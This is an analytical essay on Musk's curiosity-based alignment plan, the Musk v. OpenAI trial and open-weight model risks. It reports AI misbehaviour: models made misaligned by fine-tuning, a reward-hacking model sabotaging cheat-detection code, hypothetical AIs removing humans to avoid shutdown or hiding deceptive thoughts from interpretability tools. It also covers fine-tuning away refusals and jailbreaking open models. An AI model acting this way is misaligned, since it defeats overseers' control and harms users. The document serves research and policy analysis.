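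Which developer is first could matter if that developer can choose the AI's goals and the AI keeps them after it outgrows human control. Parents lose control of their children too, but still influence what kind of adults they become. So Musk's reason for joining the race depends on whether xAI can give an AI a lasting goal, and whether curiosity is the right one.

### The curiosity argument

Musk has not set out the argument formally, but it needs roughly these premises:

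1. A developer can train a superintelligent AI to pursue, above all else, an understanding of the universe.
2. The AI's idea of what is interesting will be close to ours.
3. It will find humanity more interesting than anything it could make from the same resources.
4. It will learn more by keeping people alive than by studying them in some other way.
5. People will have good lives if an AI keeps them alive because they interest it.

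Musk told Patel that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties. If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. People might still survive if one were false, but they would need some other protection.

Scott Alexander, who had criticised OpenAI's plan in 2015, answered Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He thought that nobody could reliably train an AI to have any chosen goal, including curiosity, because training rewards behaviour and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI rewarded for acting curiously might discover Mayan ruins in Guatemala and send probes to Neptune's moons because it had learned to be curious in the human sense. But it might do the same things because it had learned to maximise its knowledge of every atom in the solar system. An AI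 with that goal could decide to destroy the solar system, since an empty one would leave it nothing to be ignorant about.

Experiments with much simpler systems show how a formula for curiosity can go wrong. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 games and other simulated environments, rewarding them only for reaching situations they had failed to predict. Many of the agents learned to play surprisingly well. But when the researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to random channels, the agent took much longer to learn to get through the maze, because it could never predict the next picture and so kept being rewarded for changing the channel. Better formulas can avoid this problem, but it is close to Alexander's worry that an AI might find random noise more interesting than people.

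People are also curious about some facts and not others. The number of grains of sand on a beach is as much a fact about the universe as the cause of a disease, but hardly anyone would spend a career trying to find it. An AI would need to share many of our values to share our sense of what is worth knowing, and giving it those values is the problem Musk hoped to avoid.

Even if the AI has the right kind of curiosity, it might find something more interesting than humans. When Patel asked whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk answered that they were more interesting than rocks. But a superintelligence could instead use the same matter to create new species or new kinds of minds. Musk replied that identical robots would add little and that wiping out humanity would destroy information. Thezvi pointed out that the AI could make the robots different.

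Musk's better reply was that killing everyone would gain the AI very little. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest would lose little by leaving the Earth's share to humans. But a new superintelligence would at first depend on power stations and factories on Earth, and people could try to switch it off or build a competitor. It might have a reason to get rid of them, however interesting they were.

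An AI could also be interested in people without caring about them. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander wrote, "but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He noted that researchers had built colonies of happy rats, learned what they wanted to know, and gone back to testing how long rats would struggle before drowning. A curious AI might likewise study human happiness and then turn to suffering, or dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest.

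Patel compared people's future with that of chimpanzees, noting that humans try to understand the universe but have not expanded chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that humans have set up protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. But chimpanzees are endangered, and for decades scientists infected some of them with hepatitis in medical research. If people ended up in the same position, humanity might survive while many people suffered. Shin made a similar point with Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer keeps the last five humans alive to torture them.

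### The case for a simple goal

The best defence of Musk's plan is that a simple goal may be easier to give an AI than a moral code. People disagree about morality, and a developer has to judge moral answers by asking people, who may prefer an answer because it flatters them. The developer can more easily test whether an AI understands the world, by checking whether its predictions come true. Musk told Patel that "Reality is the best verifier", and pointed out that a rocket with a design error will blow up.

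Alexander sympathized with part of this. He found it creepy to give an AI the morality of one person or culture, and feared that it could stop people from making moral progress. If we had given a superintelligence the values of a society that accepted slavery, it might have preserved slavery. An AI that kept learning might correct mistakes its makers did not know they had made, but only if studying the world can reveal moral mistakes.

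But testing an AI against reality shows only whether it is right about the world. Patel objected that an AI could design an engine that works and still lie to the engineers about what else it had done. He also pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had made real discoveries. Musk answered that a scientist who cannot escape a system will do physics within it. That is probably true of many such scientists, but it means someone can be rigorous about physics and still help a brutal government.

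Musk does not expect testing an AI against reality to reveal every problem. He also wants tools that look inside the AI and trace a mistake or an attempted deception back to the training that caused it, and he praised Anthropic's work on this. Such tools would help a developer check whether an AI was really curious or only behaved that way in training. Thezvi worried that Musk would also use the tools to train the AI. If a developer penalises every deceptive thought the tools detect, the AI may learn to think in ways they cannot read.

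Alexander wanted developers to work first on AI that follows orders. If an obedient AI starts experimenting on people, its owner can tell it to stop, but the owner of an AI driven only by curiosity may not be able to persuade it to stop. Musk could reply that obedience will not last once AI is vastly more intelligent than people, but obedient systems could be useful for years before then and could help people work out how to make more intelligent AI safe. Musk's company seems to want obedience from its products too, since it has released Grok Bot, an agent that drafts emails and writes code for users.

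### HAL and the argument against lying

Musk also argues against making an AI lie, and this argument does not depend on whether humans are interesting. He told Patel that making an AI politically correct, so that it says things it does not believe or has incompatible axioms, can make it "go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of a spaceship's crew. In Musk's account, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith but also to keep them from learning what it was, so it decided to deliver them dead.

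Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the story with Stanley Kubrick, supported much of this reading in his sequel, *2010*, where HAL's creator concludes that the order to hide the mission's purpose conflicted with what he had designed HAL to do. Thezvi, however, thought that HAL had done what its orders said instead of what people wanted. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) likewise argued that HAL was frightening because it followed the logic of its mission, not because it went insane. If they are right, even a perfectly honest computer could kill people because somebody gave it careless orders.

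We can't determine how real AI behaves from a story, and Musk's warning about lying combines several different problems. An AI that starts from a false belief may reach false conclusions, as an engineer will if she has the wrong melting point for steel. Such an AI is inaccurate but may still be honest.

Contradictory beliefs are a worse problem in formal logic, because a reasoner can prove anything from them. Suppose an AI accepts both "the door is open" and "the door is not open". From the first statement it can infer "the door is open or the crew must die". Since it also accepts that the door is not open, it can conclude that the crew must die. But language models do not derive everything that follows from a list of axioms. They are trained on internet text that contains many contradictions, and they can still answer most questions sensibly.

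Lying is more directly a safety problem. An AI rewarded for saying things it internally represents as false may learn that deceiving people is acceptable, and its overseers need to be able to trust what it tells them. But an AI can be tactful without lying, for example by declining to rank the world's religions. Musk wants Grok to say what is "correct, not politically correct", but this works only if its trainers know which answers are correct. If they are wrong about a controversial question, they will train it to repeat a falsehood while believing they have made it more truthful.

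### Emergent misalignment

Since 2025, researchers have found that teaching a model one bad habit can change its behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect they call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a user's request for coding help with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

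The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

The researchers also trained a model on secure code, which did not have this effect. In another version, they kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. That model learned to write the same flawed code but gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. This is probably because a model draws a general lesson from its examples. If it secretly gives people flawed code, it learns to act like someone who wants to harm them, but if the user asked for that code, it learns to be helpful.

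*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing Musk's claim. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of the models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. Of the three datasets, the bad medical advice provides the best evidence for Musk's claim, because it trained a model to tell people false things.

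Cheating can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model at Anthropic that learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems. When they asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. They then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but its other misaligned behaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

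These results support Musk's general worry that teaching an AI to deceive people in one area may make it dangerous in others. They do not show that political correctness has this effect, because the researchers trained their models to harm users or to cheat, which is not much like training a chatbot to be polite about religion. The security class and the permission to cheat also suggest that how a model interprets its instructions matters most. A developer who openly tells a model to avoid a subject may therefore run less risk than one who trains it to present a falsehood as fact.

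The same findings point to a risk in Musk's own approach. Training a model to be provocative, to make it less politically correct, also gives it a narrow set of examples from which it may learn something broader. Avoiding lies would also remove only one source of danger. An honest AI could still have a harmful goal, though it would at least answer truthfully if people asked about its plans. That would help much more if people could still stop it, which Musk expects will eventually be impossible.

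### The Waluigi effect

Musk also thinks that teaching an AI to be good makes it easier for the AI to become evil. He called this the "morality inversion problem", or Waluigi, after the Nintendo character who is the opposite of the hero Luigi. He said in 2023 that "if you program Luigi, you inherently get Waluigi", and that this made him worry about OpenAI's methods.

The idea has a rough basis in how models work. Researchers who find the internal pattern for a trait such as honesty can often strengthen it to make the model more honest, or reverse it to make the model less honest. A model that represents good behaviour precisely may therefore also contain most of what it needs to behave badly.

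Alexander saw little evidence that this happened in practice. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard to oppose Nazism, and when he asked it to praise a series of historical figures, it refused to say anything good about Hitler. He had never seen the training turn it into a Nazi.

Emergent misalignment makes the worry more plausible than it was in 2023, because a few thousand bad examples can make a helpful model act maliciously. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an internal pattern that the researchers linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. But the researchers also produced emergent misalignment in models that had received no safety training, so moral training cannot be the only source of the evil character. A model could also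 learn it from the villains in the books and websites it was trained on.

Musk's alternative would have the same problem. Alexander wrote that if every goal brings its opposite with it, a maximally curious AI could turn into a maximally incurious one that much prefers boring moon rocks to interesting humans.

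## What the later claims kept from the 2015 argument

Meta, Mistral and xAI each kept some of the premises of OpenAI's 2015 case for openness, but none of them kept the nonprofit.

| Premise | OpenAI in 2015 | Meta | Mistral | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous advanced AI is | It could do enormous damage if people build or use it badly | It is dangerous mainly if a few people, or AI itself, gain too much power | Extreme risks are "still science fiction" | It could kill all or nearly all of humanity |
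| Whether one holder is the worst case | Yes | Yes | Control by a few companies is the main danger | A monopoly is undesirable, but the AI's goals matter more |
| Whether the many can check the few | Yes, because most people are good | Yes, because people have competing interests | Yes, if countries and businesses have their own AI | Rival laboratories can test each other's models, but people will probably lose control in the end |
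| Whether the developer must be free of profit motives | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whether openness may end when models grow dangerous | Yes, though the founders said so mainly in private | Yes, for some models | It planned to hold back its strongest models, apparently for commercial reasons | Safety does not depend on openness |

### Danger and remedy

Meta's argument is closest to the original. Altman and Zuckerberg both wanted to prevent a monopoly by giving AI to as many people as possible. But OpenAI's founders also worried about badly built AI, whoever owned it. Zuckerberg treats an AI that escapes control as one more possible monopolist, so he expects wide distribution to work against it too.

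He also has a different reason for thinking that many holders would be safe. Altman relied on most people being good. In its August 2026 essay, Meta assumes only that people and institutions will check one another because their interests compete. This is easier to believe, since a company will watch its rivals even if nobody there is public-spirited. However, rivals mostly protect themselves. Two chemical companies may fight in court over a patent while both pollute the same river, and neither gains by defending the people who drink from it.

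Zuckerberg also relies on the state more than Altman did. He expects the police and the military to have more compute than criminals, and sometimes better models, and he writes that defenders must always have more power. A government with that advantage could probably stop Dr. Evil. It could also become the single dominant power that the founders feared, and Zuckerberg himself lists government tyranny among the risks of AI. He wants individuals to have most of the power and the authorities to have more than any criminal, but he does not explain how the authorities could have that advantage over criminals without also having it over everyone else.

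Mensch kept OpenAI's remedy of sharing AI openly but rejected the fear of extinction, which makes his position more consistent than OpenAI's was. Alexander, an early critic of OpenAI, had conceded that sharing AI made the most sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, and Mensch's view of the technology is close to that. OpenAI's founders wanted to share something they thought might do enormous damage, and they resolved the conflict within three weeks by agreeing to share less later. Mensch faces less of a conflict, but his case for openness would be much weaker if he turned out to be wrong about extreme risks.

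In 2015 Musk thought the best defence was to give AI to as many people as possible, but by 2023 he was looking for safety in the AI's own goals. He kept part of the idea of distribution, since he wants competing laboratories to test each other's models, though that involves only a handful of laboratories rather than everyone. The change makes sense given his forecast that people will lose control of AI, because then it matters less how many of them own it.

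### The missing nonprofit

Karpathy said in 2015 that OpenAI was a nonprofit mainly because of incentives, and he gave Facebook as an example of a company with no strong reason to share all its research. Facebook is now Meta, and Zuckerberg makes the reverse argument, that the need to win customers will make companies align their agents with users. He also claims that most other labs build AI for companies and governments while Meta builds it for individuals, so individuals will have more power if Meta succeeds.

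Zuckerberg accepts part of the 2015 concern. He writes that nobody, including him, should alone decide how people use superintelligence, and Meta has given its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. He also acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled. A founder who controls the votes can replace directors who disagree with him, so this protection depends partly on his continued support.

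Mistral was a business from the start. *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, Mistral's account of its own history, dates the company's first investment round to 13 June 2023, eight days after its first employee started.

xAI came slightly closer to the 2015 model at first. Musk registered it in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must consider a public benefit as well as the shareholders' interests. Its shareholders could still collect profits, so it was never a charity. CNBC reported in August 2025, on the basis of state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. At that time, Musk was suing OpenAI in a California court for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

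Dropping the nonprofit premise affects the rest of the argument, because a company that publishes models to help its business may stop publishing them when the business changes, and its shareholders will probably want it to.

OpenAI's own history shows that nonprofit status was not enough either. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described that history in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued after a January 2026 hearing. After OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it transferred to it all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. The nonprofit was due a share of the remaining profits only after investors had received more than $250 billion.

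### What "open" meant in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk dropped his first suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court that August. He said he had given OpenAI about $38 million on the condition that it remain a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI denied that he had attached any conditions. Its lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors there was no record of a promise to stay a nonprofit forever or to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

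Much of the dispute between Musk and OpenAI depended on the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware in December 2015. It said that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", a line OpenAI (2025) quoted when asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. Musk could cite the words "open source", while OpenAI could cite "seek" and "when applicable", which let the organisation decide what to release.

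In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate to say that it would seek to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit. A company can distribute a technology by selling access to it, so a closed service such as ChatGPT easily fits the new wording. It is hard to see how such a service fits the old wording, unless "when applicable" allows an exception.

The email exchange of January 2016 supports OpenAI, because Musk replied "Yup" when Sutskever told him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. But Sutskever's reason was that an unscrupulous developer might use OpenAI's work to build something unsafe. By 2019 OpenAI had another reason for secrecy. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and received an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of OpenAI's models, which could not be open source during that year. Musk's agreement with an argument about safety does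 not imply that he agreed to withhold a model for an investor's benefit.

In March 2018, before the deal, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded "an open effort" to gather talent so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email shows that an experienced outsider understood OpenAI to be an open project, but Scott was guessing at what the donors wanted, so it does not prove that Musk set a condition.

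Much of the evidence from 2017 was about profit. In September, Musk told the other founders to continue as a nonprofit or do something on their own, and said he would stop funding them until they committed themselves. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". He probably meant a benefit corporation, the kind of company Musk later chose for xAI. These records are strong evidence of a dispute over ownership and money, but are of little use in judging whether OpenAI had promised to publish its models.

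At the trial, Musk presented openness and nonprofit status as parts of one idea. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reported that he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and his answer was "An open-source nonprofit". But he would have accepted a small for-profit subsidiary "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog", Quartz (2026) reported. The Mendocino Voice reported that, under cross-examination, he said the 2019 and 2021 investments had not been a problem because OpenAI had capped the returns. The 2019 investment came with the ban on open-sourcing a model, though Musk may not have known about that term.

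OpenAI's lawyers tried to show that Musk had wanted control more than openness. Musk admitted seeking a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but said later investors would have diluted his share, according to PBS. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk had also wanted control to pass to his children after his death.

In her closing argument, covered in KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why Musk had not made xAI a nonprofit open-source company if he really believed that AGI required one. Musk had already answered on the stand that for-profit companies can be socially beneficial, and OpenAI could give the same answer. Still, Eddy's question was about what Musk believed in 2023, while the case was about what OpenAI had promised him years earlier, and a donor can hold a charity to a promise even if he has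 since changed his mind about its value.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine advisory jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Rogers adopted their verdict and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not reach the allegations themselves, so they did not decide what the promise was. In January, Rogers had ruled that there was a genuine dispute over whether Musk had attached his two conditions, and the trial did not resolve it. She also kept existential risk outside the scope of the trial, so the court did not consider whether openness makes AI safer.

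Some of the best evidence that Musk cared about openness also suggested that he had waited too long to sue. When Microsoft got an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, he said publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open". This was well before he had a competing AI company, but also almost four years before he filed the suit that went to trial. He had also testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that Altman and Brockman wanted a "closed-source maximum-profit entity". At the trial he said he had concluded only in late 2022 that they were betraying their promise.

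Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult, because whether he had sued too late was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

### Founding stories told later

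Many retellings of OpenAI's founding make its promise of openness sound firmer than it was. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI was meant to open-source its technology so that no one company could control it. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* described a commitment to let others freely use its models, code and research. Even Rogers left out the words "when applicable" when she quoted the certificate's promise in the background to her order.

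OpenAI has simplified the story in its own favour. In its 2025 motion, OpenAI says that the founders discussed a mission before they set up the organisation, and gives that mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Those words come from later documents, including the Charter of 2018 and the amended certificate of 2020. In the launch post of December 2015, the founders' stated goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The motion's summary leaves out that freedom from financial pressure.

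Musk testified that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species over machines. Altman's May 2015 email to Musk shows that the rivalry with Google was real at the time. The founders left the rivalry out of their launch post, but both sides used it at the trial. Musk said it explained why OpenAI had to be open and nonprofit, while Savitt argued that Musk's real concern had been beating Google.

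Meta began making its safety argument after it had released its first open models. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that Meta's mission since its founding had been to put power in people's hands. But Meta did not mention preventing a concentration of power when it announced LLaMA in February 2023. The balance-of-power argument may still be Zuckerberg's sincere reason for supporting open models now.

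In 2023 Mistral's founders told investors that safety was one of the company's "North stars". Mistral's current history of the company lists openness, transparency, cost efficiency and responsibility, but does not mention safety. Its explanation of why the founders wanted openness does match their complaint to investors in 2023 about secretive competitors.

Musk has been more consistent about xAI's purpose than about its legal form. In April 2023, before he launched the company, he was already citing safety as a reason to build a truth-seeking AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that during the trial three years later, he again portrayed himself as a leading advocate for AI safety and OpenAI as consumed by profit. By then xAI belonged to SpaceX and had stopped being a benefit corporation about two years earlier.

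## Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers

When a company publishes a model's weights, a bank's security team and the criminals trying to rob the bank can download the same file at the same time. Meta's and Mistral's safety claims both depend on defenders gaining more from this access than attackers do. Zuckerberg argued this mainly through thought experiments, but by late 2026 open models were good enough at hacking for researchers to measure what people could do with them.

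The answer may differ between hacking and biological weapons. A company can fix a flaw in its software and send the fix to millions of computers within days. But people stay vulnerable to a new virus until scientists develop a vaccine or treatment and enough people receive it.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the risk it adds to what people could do without it. Suppose a new model will write convincing emails that trick people into giving away their passwords. Criminals wrote such emails long before language models existed, and they can already get other models to write them.

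Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for estimating marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who might do what to whom.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
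4. Show how much releasing the weights adds to the risk.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

For the fraudulent emails, the second step would be to count the ones criminals already send, and the third to find out how many of those the spam filters catch. If the filters catch the model's emails just as often, the marginal risk is probably small, however fluent the emails are.

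Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in 2024 was not enough to establish whether the marginal risk of open models was large or small for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Past studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions, which partly explained why experts disagreed. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with what people already have.

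The result also depends heavily on how well the safeguards on closed models work. An open model gives criminals little that is new if they can easily talk an equally capable closed model out of its refusals, but a great deal if the closed model's safeguards hold.

Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose every new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added only three points, but after ten releases the top score among open models will have risen by 30 points, and nobody can withdraw the models.

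### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to estimate how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Other developers had usually reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests, which is a weak measure of risk for a model that anyone can retrain. The OpenAI researchers assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

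They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another in hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions.

| Test | Result after retraining |
|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | Rose from 0%, because the released model refused to answer, to above the experts' score of about 20% |
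| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Still below experts |
| Four biology tests, compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one test, worse on the other three |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly better, but within the margin of error and below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | No successes without hints |

The hacking version improved so little because it failed mostly for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as managing time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk discovery on a live system.

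According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach its "High" level of danger in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

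This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, though the comparison with o3 is partly circular. In biology, the researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, which they treated as the most attackers could get from the closed model. Attackers who could not get past o3's safeguards would gain more from gpt-oss than the comparison suggests. On the other hand, the researchers did not retrain the rival open models, so those may have been more dangerous than their scores implied.

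OpenAI was also judging its own product. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, ran further tests with the researchers. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, but warned that small additions could accumulate over successive releases.

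### Safeguards that survive retraining

Developers would have a stronger case for releasing weights if they could build in safeguards that attackers could not remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier attempts and reports that attackers could consistently undo the safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights, so removing the safeguards takes very little computation compared with training a model. Refusals are fragile because the model still contains the knowledge it has learned to withhold.

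O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to keep the knowledge out of the models from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main part of the training. Another version used a small AI model to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This kind of filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

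The researchers then tested the models with harmless questions about knowledge that a maker of biological weapons would also need. The filtered models did badly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That made filtering more than ten times as durable as the best safeguards the researchers added after training.

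However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information if a user or a search tool supplies it. None of the defences in the study withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The 300 million tokens are also only about 0.05% of the original training text, and an attacker with the budget OpenAI imagined could use far more.

Light filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. A strict filter probably works better, but a model that has read nothing about dangerous viruses will be less useful to someone developing a vaccine.

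Filtering is less promising for hacking. Repairing a security flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it, so a developer could hardly remove what attackers need without also removing what defenders need.

In practice, the leading open models have had weak safeguards. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is strong at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory, had a similar experience with earlier open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but asking again a few times was enough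 to get it to comply.

Many people do not need to remove the safeguards themselves. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertised them as free of guardrails, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. People had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. ThreatDown sells protection against such threats, and a download count does not show how many users meant harm.

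### How far open models trail closed ones

If the best closed model is always ahead, defenders can use it to prepare before attackers get an equally good open model. Researchers measure this lead as the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open model to match it. Most of their estimates are between four and ten months.

| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models trail |
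|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests, with questions that are not public | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate of how far open models trail the frontier in hacking, based on GLM-5.3. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat. For general ability, Epoch AI averaged the gap since January 2026.

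*How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 tests, suggests that public tests may overstate how capable open models are. One likely reason is that developers can train on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. For hacking, a reasonable estimate of the lag is about half a year, but it could be wrong by several months.

A lead of six months is also worth more when models improve quickly. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, but found it about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. In April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared, AISI observed some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. It warned that the gap it had measured could not be used to predict how soon open models would make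 the same jump.

By August, GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, slightly ahead of the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. CAISI had measured 32% on ExploitBench for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which had beaten GLM-5.2.

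If open models are better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, this should help defenders, who can repair a flaw without exploiting it. But GLM-5.3 can also carry out attacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A year earlier, the retrained gpt-oss had failed to get through any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The tests were different, but OpenAI's reassuring result about hacking soon stopped being true of open models.

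### What a few months buy in cybersecurity

Anthropic tried to use its lead to help defenders. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and better ways of directing them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concluded that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

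A developer of open models can also give defenders a head start, though a shorter one. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Developers can find flaws this way without releasing a model, so the list is better evidence that AI helps defenders than that open weights help them.

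Finding a flaw does not protect users until they install the patch, and attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built eight working attacks from them by itself. Epoch AI later ran a similar test with GLM-5.3, an open model. Firefox's code is public, so a patch can appear there before users receive the update that contains it. GLM-5.3 turned such patches into attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim.

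Defenders therefore have to install security updates faster than attackers can study them. That is feasible for a browser that updates itself, but a hospital may have to test an update before installing it on a scanner, and the scanner's manufacturer may no longer supply updates.

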